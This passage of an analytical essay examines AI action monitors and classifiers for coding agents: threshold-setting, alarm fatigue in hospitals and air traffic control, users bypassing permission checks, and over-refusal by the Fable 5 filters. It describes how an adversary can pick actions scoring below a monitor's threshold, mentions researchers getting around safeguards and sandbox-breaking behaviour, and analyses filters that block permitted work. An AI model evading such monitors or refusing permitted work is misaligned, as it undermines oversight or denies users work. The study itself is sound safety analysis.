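The formula requires a base rate, and operators rarely have a good estimate of it. If the shop examines 10,000 independent actions and finds none harmful, it can be 95 percent confident that *p* is below about 0.03 percent. The true rate might be close to that limit or a thousand times lower, so the required likelihood ratio could vary by a factor of a thousand. Sah and Stiglitz assume that the organisation knows the quality of its projects.

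Experience should improve the estimated base rate, but it can also mislead. Nesse describes how an animal should become jumpier after each real attack and calmer after harmless encounters. People who have panic attacks seem to respond to each false alarm as if the danger had been real, which lowers their threshold and makes further attacks more likely. An operator can fall into the same loop by counting every block as a harmful action caught. Each block then raises the estimated base rate, so the formula gives a lower threshold and the monitor blocks more. Investigating a sample of the blocked actions before adjusting *p* would break the loop.

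A second difficulty is that some losses have no obvious upper limit. As *H* grows, the required likelihood ratio falls towards zero, until the monitor should block any action with the slightest chance of causing the disaster. Nesse describes the smoke detector principle as a restatement of Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward justifies betting on God however small the probability. The principle has the same weakness as the wager, since anyone who can imagine a large enough catastrophe can justify blocking any action.

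Blocking can also do unlimited harm. A vetoed rollback may leave faulty payment software running, and if both *H* and *C* are enormous and uncertain, their ratio gives no guidance. Ordinary businesses can put a rough ceiling on the ratio. If the worst a deletion can do is bankrupt a shop worth $2 million, and a mistaken block costs $20, *H*/*C* is at most 100,000. At a base rate of one in 1,000, that ceiling is far above 13,850, the ratio at which blocking everything beats auto mode's filter. It is sensible to take such deletions out of base permission, or to reduce the loss by keeping backups that the agent cannot reach.

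The third difficulty is that an adversary who learns where the threshold is can choose actions that score below it. The hit rate that the operator measured on past actions, and the ROC curve drawn from it, then no longer apply. Haselton and Nettle list deception among the reasons why social judgements are uncertain, but their model treats it as one more source of noise, and noise doesn't respond to the threshold. For example, a stick looks just as much like a snake after an animal becomes more cautious.

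Lowering the threshold leaves such an adversary fewer actions to choose from, but the operator can't calculate how much this improves safety, because *p* and *h* both depend on what the adversary does next.

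## How people respond to too many warnings

The threshold formula treats the hit rate as a property of the monitor, but when people handle the warnings, the overall hit rate also depends on what they do. Suppose the shop's monitor flags 80 percent of harmful deletions, and a tired developer lifts nine in ten of its blocks without investigating. The shop then stops only 8 percent of harmful deletions.

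Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond less to warnings after seeing many false or trivial ones. It affects a veto-only design when people review the vetoes, can override them, or can switch the monitor off. It can also make the base permission less effective, because a developer who approves every prompt by reflex no longer checks anything.

A veto that nobody can override doesn't tire anyone, but it does hold up the work it blocks. If a monitor blocks the deletion of an old server log, for example, the disk fills up and somebody has to find space elsewhere. Few vetoes are that firm in practice. Even the hard denials in Claude Code's auto mode last only until the user leaves the mode.

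People stop believing warnings when too many are false, and the remedy is a more accurate monitor. Having too many warnings to read would wear people out even if every one were correct, so the remedy for that is to send fewer. Most of the evidence mixes these two problems.

### Compliance and reliance

People respond to the absence of a warning from a monitor as well as to its warnings. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer uses "compliance" for the tendency to act on a warning and "reliance" for the tendency to relax when there is none. Meyer had suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), after an experiment in which people used a warning system poorly whether or not it was valid.

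An ideal user's compliance would depend only on the probability of harm after a warning, and their reliance only on the probability of harm when the monitor is silent. If the false-alarm rate of the shop's monitor rises from 5 to 20 percent, the probability of harm after a warning falls from 14 to about 4 percent, while the probability of harm when the monitor is silent hardly changes. The developer should then take warnings less seriously, but has no new reason to worry about silence.

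Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 recorded trials. Some students had no help. The others had a spoken warning aid that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

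| Aid | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Response time after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s |

(For the students without an aid, the time runs from the failure itself.)

False alarms clearly reduced compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a real failure as those with a perfect aid, and almost twice as long as those with no aid. They still agreed with 93 percent of the correct alarms, but they seem to have stopped to check the gauge each time. Even so, they wrongly agreed with about a third of the false alarms. Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid was prone to misses trusted its alarms completely and responded at once.

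False alarms also reduced reliance, which would not happen with an ideal user. The aid that gave them never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Instead they kept looking at the gauge, and their steering suffered. Their tracking error before any alarm or failure averaged 243, compared with 98 to 131 for the groups with a perfect aid or none. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm immediately but may not notice a miss until much later, if at all, so false alarms do more to convince them that the aid is simply bad.

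The veto-only rule needs high compliance and no reliance, so these results are less discouraging for it than they seem. A reviewer who reads every deletion because they don't trust the monitor to catch all the bad ones is doing what the rule requires, though their other work will suffer, as the students' steering did. The slower response to real alarms also matters less, because a blocked deletion, unlike a failing machine, can wait for a second look. The danger is that reviewers will stop taking that second look. The students could check an alarm within seconds by reading a gauge, and 40 of their 72 alarms were correct. But a developer may need half an hour to investigate an unexplained score, and five or six warnings in seven may be false.

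### Cry wolf, in the laboratory and on the ward

In the experiments behind *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how a warning loses credibility when the threat never arrives, which he called the "false alarm effect". Volunteers expecting an electric shock received three warnings as it approached and had three minutes to protect themselves. Breznitz looked for the effect in both their fear and their protective actions. Most of those who protected themselves did so straight after the first warning, although they could have waited for the later ones. If reviewers behave similarly, they decide what to do about a flag almost immediately, based largely on the monitor's existing reputation.

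Hospitals have the most data on real alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every bedside monitor alarm over 31 days in five intensive care units, which had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms. Of these, 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

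Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found 88.8 percent of them false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to need treatment. Some of the most urgent alarms keep sounding until a clinician silences them, and a patient can set one off by brushing their teeth.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. They illustrate the consequences with a 2010 death in which a patient's heart slowed and then stopped after several low heart rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing any of them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

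Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 studies. In one, 93 percent of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Others describe nurses turning alarms off or walking past them, and report that alarms from empty rooms cut response rates by up to half. But the review accepted studies regardless of their quality, and much of the evidence is self-reported. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* adds that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue or established how closely it follows the number of alarms. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer.

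Cameras measure people's responses to alarms better than questionnaires do. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* summarises a video study led by Christopher Bonafide at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Nurses' response times rose by 15 percent with every hour of the shift. They took 10.7 minutes to respond after an earlier alarm and 5.5 minutes without one. But they took only 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms.

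So these nurses were still paying attention to alarms, but they sorted them by what they knew about the patient and the type of alarm, and they answered the most dangerous type quickly. A developer can't sort blocks this way when the monitor gives only a flag. If every block at the shop looks the same, a developer who can't investigate all of them can't tell which ones are important and will neglect them all equally. Even a crude label, such as the name of the rule the action matched, would help the developer sort them without explaining the verdict.

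### Air traffic controllers

Some experts work with many false alarms and show no cry-wolf effect. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined radar data around 495 live alerts, each warning a controller that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 45 percent were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 percent between control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not miss more true alerts or answer them later. They did leave more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered ones were true. A conference version of the work, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found that centres with more false alerts did not have more aircraft coming too close together.

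This is probably because the controllers barely needed the alerts. They were already watching the traffic, and often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. When one did sound, they could compare it with their own understanding of the situation. Where conflicts were hard to visualise, they relied more on the system's silence and acted less on its alerts, which is the opposite of what a veto-only design needs.

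A developer who has handed a task to a coding agent is in a much worse position than these controllers. The developer often doesn't know the situation until the monitor issues a warning, and then has to work it out from scratch to judge the warning. The controllers' alerts were also right more than half the time, although Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated by a different method that 62 percent of such alerts in en route centres were a nuisance. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 alerts from a West African system to be false. The American results give little reason to expect controllers to keep responding to alerts like those, and when only one action in a thousand is harmful, a monitor's false alarm rate can easily be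 closer to the West African system's.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent in manual mode shows approval prompts to ask a person for base permission. These prompts are not a monitor's warnings, because nothing has judged the action dangerous. But nearly all of the actions are harmless, so the prompts resemble an alarm that is nearly always false.

In its August 2026 announcement making auto mode the default, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive user who refused only harmful actions would approve 99.9 percent. Anthropic contrasts the 3 percent of prompts that users refuse with the 39 percent of the agent's plans that they reject, which suggests that people read what they consider worth reading. But users reject plans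 for many reasons besides danger, so the difference doesn't show how inattentive they are to prompts.

Anthropic's experiment measured attention more directly. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Auto mode's classifier judged the same 1,053 commands.

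The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also gives the number of commands on which each side caught what the other missed, from which the whole comparison follows:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

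With only the tester's approval, 910 dangerous commands would have run. A veto-only design, which runs a command only if the tester approves it and the classifier doesn't block it, would have let 110 through. Letting the classifier approve commands in the tester's place would have let 116 through, so all the interruptions from prompting testers stopped only six more dangerous commands. Testers refused 15 percent of the dangerous commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5 percent of the ones it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

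This is a serious argument for substitution, since base permission from a person adds little if the person approves everything. But the argument holds only if the classifier is sound. If somebody took over the classifier and kept it silent, the tester's 13.6 percent would be the only protection left.

There are also reasons to be careful with the numbers. Anthropic sells Claude Code, designed the comparison and used the result to justify changing its own product's default. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer guarding a production database might well do better. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. A monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

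The share of dangerous commands the testers refused also fell as prompts accumulated, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Alarm fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, which fatigue can't explain and shorter sessions wouldn't fix.

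Data from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

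The results also raise a question about auto mode's practice of returning decisions to the user after repeated blocks. By then the session looks riskier than most, and the user may catch far less than the classifier. The user does at least know about the blocks, while the testers in the experiment had no comparable information.

### Switching the checks off

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that half of command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that 62 percent had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. Nearly all users with an allow rule had a very broad one. Five percent of all users allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any command to an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.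 The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues, in their account of Auto-review, describe users switching to Full Access mode, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything, in response to frequent prompts. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with `--yolo`, an option that removes both the sandbox and the approvals. With Auto-review on, sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often.

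Fatigue does not explain all of this behavior, since some users run agents in disposable environments where skipping the prompts risks little. But these choices do more damage than approving one bad command out of fatigue. A broad allow rule, for example, widens the base permission for every later session, which weakens the veto-only guarantee.

The same pressure can lead people to remove the monitor. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that its engineers had been drifting towards bypassing permission checks before it adopted auto mode. It also said that auto mode's classifier had denied at least one action in about 10 percent of its sessions since mid-May. That rate is evidently tolerable when the agent usually finds another way. The shop's developer, facing several unexplained blocks a day, might uninstall the monitor, which would reduce its hit rate to zero.

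### Raising fewer warnings

OpenAI tried to prevent this in a code reviewer, a model that comments on proposed changes to software. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say they prioritized precision, the share of warnings that are correct, over recall, another name for the hit rate. They reason that users bypass a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome", so a reviewer with higher recall may catch fewer bugs in practice.

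They want a comment to be worth the reader's time. If *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* the cost of checking any comment and *F* the further damage from a false one, a comment with probability *q* of being correct is worth making when

*qS* − *V* − (1 − *q*)*F* > 0, which is the same as *q* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose a correct comment saves $100, checking any comment costs $10, and a false comment does another $10 of damage. The reviewer should then comment if it is at least 18 percent sure. If false comments also make developers stop reading, so that each one does $50 of damage, the threshold rises to 40 percent. An operator who leaves fatigue out of *F*, the damage from a false comment, will therefore set the threshold too low.

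The right threshold for a warning depends on who receives it. OpenAI limits false alarms from the reviewer, and programmers there changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments. The company tolerates many false alarms from the checks it uses while training models, since no person has to read those.

This approach suits a code reviewer better than a monitor on a production database. A missed bug may still fail a test or show up later, when somebody can fix it, but a deleted table may be gone for good. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety, which falls under the other half of Meyer's distinction. This is more tempting when the reviewer rarely wastes their time.

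### A model in which more review is less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tries to work out how many actions a monitor should send to a person. The model assumes that the person's attention runs out. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far and *K* is the number a reviewer can handle before tiring, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *K*)).

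The reviewer catches everything for the first *K* reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 percent, which happens at the 65th review when *K* = 25.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen mainly as hard cases. A language model scored the ambiguous ones for risk and fixed rules scored the clear ones. Every action above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer and the rest simply ran. If the threshold is high, dangerous actions run without review. If it is low, the reviewer tires and approves them anyway. The safest setting lay between the two:

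| Reviews before tiring (*K*) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan chose the formula for fatigue in this model without measuring it, and says the result follows from that assumption and is not a finding about real people. The percentages would not carry over to ordinary work in any case, because two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, whereas a real agent may propose one harmful action in a thousand. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, even overnight.

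The model does show when an extra review is harmful. Suppose the day's queue is long enough to exhaust the reviewer, and the monitor adds one more action at the front. The reviewer is fresh and will certainly catch that action if it is dangerous. But every later action moves back one place, and the reviewer's reliability falls from 1 to 0.2 over the day. If all the actions are equally likely to be dangerous, the expected loss in catches among the later actions is 80 percent of the gain from the added one, so the extra review is still worth having. It does net harm only if the added action is less than 80 percent as likely to be dangerous as the ones behind it.

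Holding back reviews improves safety only if the monitor can distinguish less risky actions from riskier ones. Turan's monitor distinguished them only weakly. To catch every dangerous action, it had to flag almost every harmless one too.

Turan's model also leaves out an option that a veto-only design has. In the model, any action that doesn't go to the person runs, which makes the monitor a substitute approver. The shop could instead let low-priority vetoes stand without review and save the developer's time for blocks that hold up important work. It could also write narrow rules for routine actions, such as deleting the agent's own temporary files, so that these never reach a person and don't depend on the monitor's judgement. Turan also uses the model to study an attacker who floods the reviewer on purpose, which calls for different defences.

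### Uber's test vehicle

Fear of false alarms can also lead designers to weaken a safeguard before any user complains. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

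The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier path, so it failed to predict where she was going. With 1.2 seconds left and the car travelling at about 43 miles per hour, the software calculated that a collision was imminent and that avoiding it would take harder braking than its design allowed.

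At that point the software did nothing for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that the system would detect hazards that weren't there and respond with extreme manoeuvres. During that second, either the software was meant to verify the hazard or the operator was meant to take control, but the software did not alert the operator when the second began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard only to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

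The operator was looking down towards the centre console until about a second before impact. She had looked there for about a third of the time the car was moving. According to The Nation Thailand, the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road, because she was visually distracted, as the probable cause of the crash. The delay in the car's response was thus not the main cause, and by then it was probably too late to avoid the collision. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a response can be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. But it criticised the delay, combined with the decision not to brake hard in an unavoidable crash, for removing layers of protection. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even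 when it could not prevent a collision.

The software was designed to hold back because the operator was supposed to act, but after many uneventful miles the operator was relying on the software. This was reliance in Meyer's sense, and it had developed because the system had stayed silent. When there was something to report, the system stayed silent for one more second.

Most agent actions can wait, so even an operator who distrusts a monitor's warnings has no need to copy this arrangement, in which a flagged action proceeds unless a second check confirms the danger. A car keeps moving while its software checks for danger, but the shop's agent can leave `orders_2019` where it is until somebody has looked. The monitor can hold the deletion and tell the developer at the same time, so that a false alarm delays the work and a correct one comes in time to prevent the deletion.

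## When harmless work is blocked

Holding a deletion for review does little harm if someone actually reviews it. If nobody does, the work stops, even if it was harmless. Every false alarm from a monitor with a veto is a case of over-refusal, which is the blocking of harmless requests or actions.

The shop's monitor could block too many commands because its operators set the threshold low on purpose, preferring to delay many harmless deletions rather than lose one important table. It could also be reacting to a surface feature, such as a word. If many harmful commands in its training data began with `DROP`, it might block `DROP INDEX`, which removes only a lookup aid that the database can rebuild. Or people may disagree about what is harmful. The shop's privacy officer may want `orders_2019` deleted because it holds customers' addresses, while the accountants want to keep it, so one of them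 will think the monitor is wrong whether it blocks the deletion or allows it.

Operators can raise a threshold that is too cautious, but the monitor will then miss more harmful actions. Better training or more context can stop a monitor from reacting to words, without letting more harmful actions through. None of these changes settles a dispute, so somebody with authority over the table has to do that. A developer who sees only a block can't tell which of these problems caused it.

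### The Fable 5 filters

All three causes appeared in the filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. These filters check requests to a model rather than an agent's proposed actions, but they raise the same questions about thresholds.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of security organisations with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that could stop it from answering requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or requests meant to extract its abilities for training a competing model. In what Anthropic calls a fallback, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests instead, and the user was notified. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions.

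The classifier blocked almost everything in biology, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later explained why. The company's tests suggested that Fable could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not get elsewhere. Harmful and harmless research can also look alike. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a blood pressure drug, started from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic expected skilled attackers to disguise their requests as ordinary research. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release for everyone by weeks or months.

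A filter that blocks nearly every request on a subject hardly works as a monitor. In effect, Anthropic had withdrawn base permission for biology until it had a classifier that could distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a cybersecurity classifier with a wide "safety margin". It blocks clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a further band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin allows for classifier errors, because requests that wrongly get through are more likely to come from the probably harmless band than from the clearly harmful ones.

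One early complaint came from Patro (2026), who maintains salmon, a program that uses RNA data to estimate how active genes are. *Fable is not a useful model* describes how Patro asked Fable on launch day to plan a translation of salmon's code from C++ to Rust. The system immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Opus models had already helped Patro translate several other programs.

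Translating code creates no obvious biological danger, so the classifier may have reacted to genomics vocabulary. But Anthropic was deliberately blocking nearly all biology, and salmon is a biology tool, so the company may have intended the block. Patro wanted to know the reason, but the flag for "safety concerns" did not explain it.

Users objected more strongly to a limit they could not see. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed the limit in one paragraph of Fable's 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety. Fable would give weaker help with developing leading AI models, without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03 percent of traffic, and argued that enforcing the restriction in software avoided helping those most willing to break its terms of use.

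The critics objected to the policy for different reasons. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, was appalled at losing access to a research tool in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about the policy's effect on AI research into cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

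Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limit visible. That answered Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's about power. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would not satisfy Howard, because he objects to the rule it enforces.

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers had got around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. When Fable returned on July 1, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported behaviour in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said the behaviour was low-risk and that several weaker models could do the same things. By that assessment, programmers got more false alarms for very little added safety. The classifier still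 makes sense if the alternative was to keep the model offline.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that, in the months before August, users had seen harmless requests trigger the safeguards and some sessions stop mid-task. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Fable could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and learn biology, but it still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

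If people asked much the same questions before and after the change, about 85 percent of the earlier biology fallbacks had stopped requests that Anthropic now considers safe to answer. This shows how much a cautious launch can block, but it doesn't show that Anthropic misjudged the risk in June, because the company had said from the start that it was blocking too much.

### Where the filters stand in late 2026

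Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported a further reduction of about 60 percent in cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of this came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write code that exploits them. Anthropic counts the reduction as fewer false positives, but blocks that correctly enforced the old policy were not classifier errors and are mistakes only under the new policy.

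Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that early tests showed about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40 percent fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1. Compounding the successive reductions puts biology blocks about 91 percent below their level at launch and cybersecurity blocks about 84 percent below their level before Fable 5.1. These combined figures are rough because Anthropic did not measure every step on the same products.

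Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. But its August and September announcements give no miss rates alongside the reductions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better classifiers and how much from higher thresholds, which let more harmful requests through.

Fable 5.2 still redirects penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and most biology research. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, now has similar filters. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers like Fable 5's because it is more capable than Opus 5, and that Opus 5 now answers the requests Opus 5.5 hands over.

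Whether the June filters were too strict depends partly on what they are compared with. Biologists lost little compared with no release at all, because they could still use Opus 4.8 and everyone else got a better model. But they lost a great deal compared with having a version of Fable that answered basic health questions. Anthropic could not have offered that version in June without accepting a risk it considered potentially catastrophic, though it became a more relevant comparison with each month of further work on the classifier.

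### Measuring over-refusal

The simplest way to measure over-refusal is to collect harmless requests and count how many the system blocks. XSTest, a test that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, uses 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A system that reacts to the word "kill" would wrongly block that question. The test also includes 200 unsafe prompts, so a system can't do well on the whole test by answering everything.

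OR-Bench, published in 2024, applied the idea on a larger scale, with about 80,000 harmless prompts that language models had written to look suspicious. Among the models tested, those that refused harmful prompts more often generally refused harmless ones more often too. One would expect this pattern if developers had mostly changed how cautious their models were, without making them much better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

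Both tests are good at showing when a system reacts to surface features. But a 20 percent refusal rate on prompts chosen to be confusing doesn't mean that a system refuses 20 percent of ordinary requests. The tests also need an answer key, so someone has to decide what is harmless, and the tests can't settle a dispute like the one between the shop's privacy officer and its accountants.

In 2026, evaluators of Fable 5 ran into over-refusal while trying to measure something else. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected their results. The same filters look mild or severe depending on what one counts:

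| What was counted | Share that Fable 5's filters stopped or redirected |
|---|---|
| All user sessions (Anthropic's early data) | Under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

An average over all users hides this concentration. If three sessions in 100 concern biology and the filter stops every one of them, the overall block rate is only 3 percent, but the model is useless to the people in those sessions.

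*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* also shows how an overall score can hide the damage from refusals. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Fable's score on the overall index barely changed, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, which moved it from second place to 94th.

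For coding agents, OpenAI measures over-refusal against what users had accepted. In a sample of OpenAI's traffic from March 2026, Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had accepted. They treat this as a measure of usability. But people approve nearly every prompt, including dangerous ones, so Auto-review may have been right to deny some of the remaining 0.9 percent.

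The labels on harmful actions can be doubtful too. When OpenAI's test of planted instructions included destructive deletions and data tampering, the reviewer's hit rate dropped from 99.3 to 90.2 percent. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer let most of the missed cases through because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. Whether allowing such actions counts as a miss or blocking them counts as over-refusal depends on how strict the labels are.

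### Costs that leave no trace

The shop's log has the same entry whether a block prevented harm or was needless. The table is still there in both cases, so there is no event to inspect.

When the monitor misses something, though, people notice. The accountants find their table gone, somebody writes a report, and the manager asks why the threshold was so high. A needless block may delay a developer by twenty minutes, or lead them to drop the task without telling anyone. Operators who respond to complaints will therefore tend to lower the threshold after each miss, even if the needless blocks do more harm in total. Anthropic's July classifier followed this pattern. A single report of a missed case led to government action within days, while the harmless requests that the new classifier flagged were spread over many programmers.

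The losses are even harder to see when a person never makes the request. A biologist who has heard that Fable blocks biology will use something else, so the filter's log will contain no block. The number of blocks may even fall because people have given up. This is another reason to be careful with Anthropic's reported reductions, although the company attributes them to specific changes in the classifiers.

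One way to estimate what people lose to the filter is to look at what others do with the model without it. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had helped the company's protein designers speed up parts of their work about tenfold. In later laboratory tests, nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. Biologists who had only Fable could not use these abilities, which are also the reason for the filter. The comparison overstates the loss for most of them, since few people who ask about biology are designing proteins.

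The shop can see its own losses with less effort. Whoever investigates a sample of its blocks could also record what happened to each task afterwards. A block may have delayed a developer by only five minutes, or the server may have run out of space the next day, a far greater loss than anyone would guess from the log.

### What can follow a veto

How much a false alarm costs depends on what happens after it. On GPQA Diamond, the same filter cost Fable almost 38 percentage points when a refusal ended the matter, compared with a run in which Opus 4.8 stepped in. There are several possible responses to a veto:

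| Response | Effect on harmless work | Who can approve after a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | It stops | Nobody |
| A weaker model | It continues with less capable help | Nobody, if the weaker model has its own permission and filters |
| A retry by another route | It continues if the agent finds one | Nobody, if the new action faces the same checks |
| Human review | It waits for a person | The reviewer |
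| Trusted access | It continues for verified users | Whoever verifies users, in advance |

Outright refusal is the simplest form of the veto-only rule. Anthropic uses it when someone tries to extract the reasoning of Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. Developers who use Fable through its API also get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

Falling back to a weaker model doesn't turn a warning into an approval, because the user already had permission to send the request to that model, and its own safety systems can still block it. However, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so one flag can affect the rest of the conversation. If the original request is still in the conversation, switching back may set off the filter again.

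Falling back to a weaker model works when the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities. For example, a request about viruses is less dangerous if the model answering it knows less. Falling back doesn't help the shop, because a weaker agent can also delete `orders_2019`.

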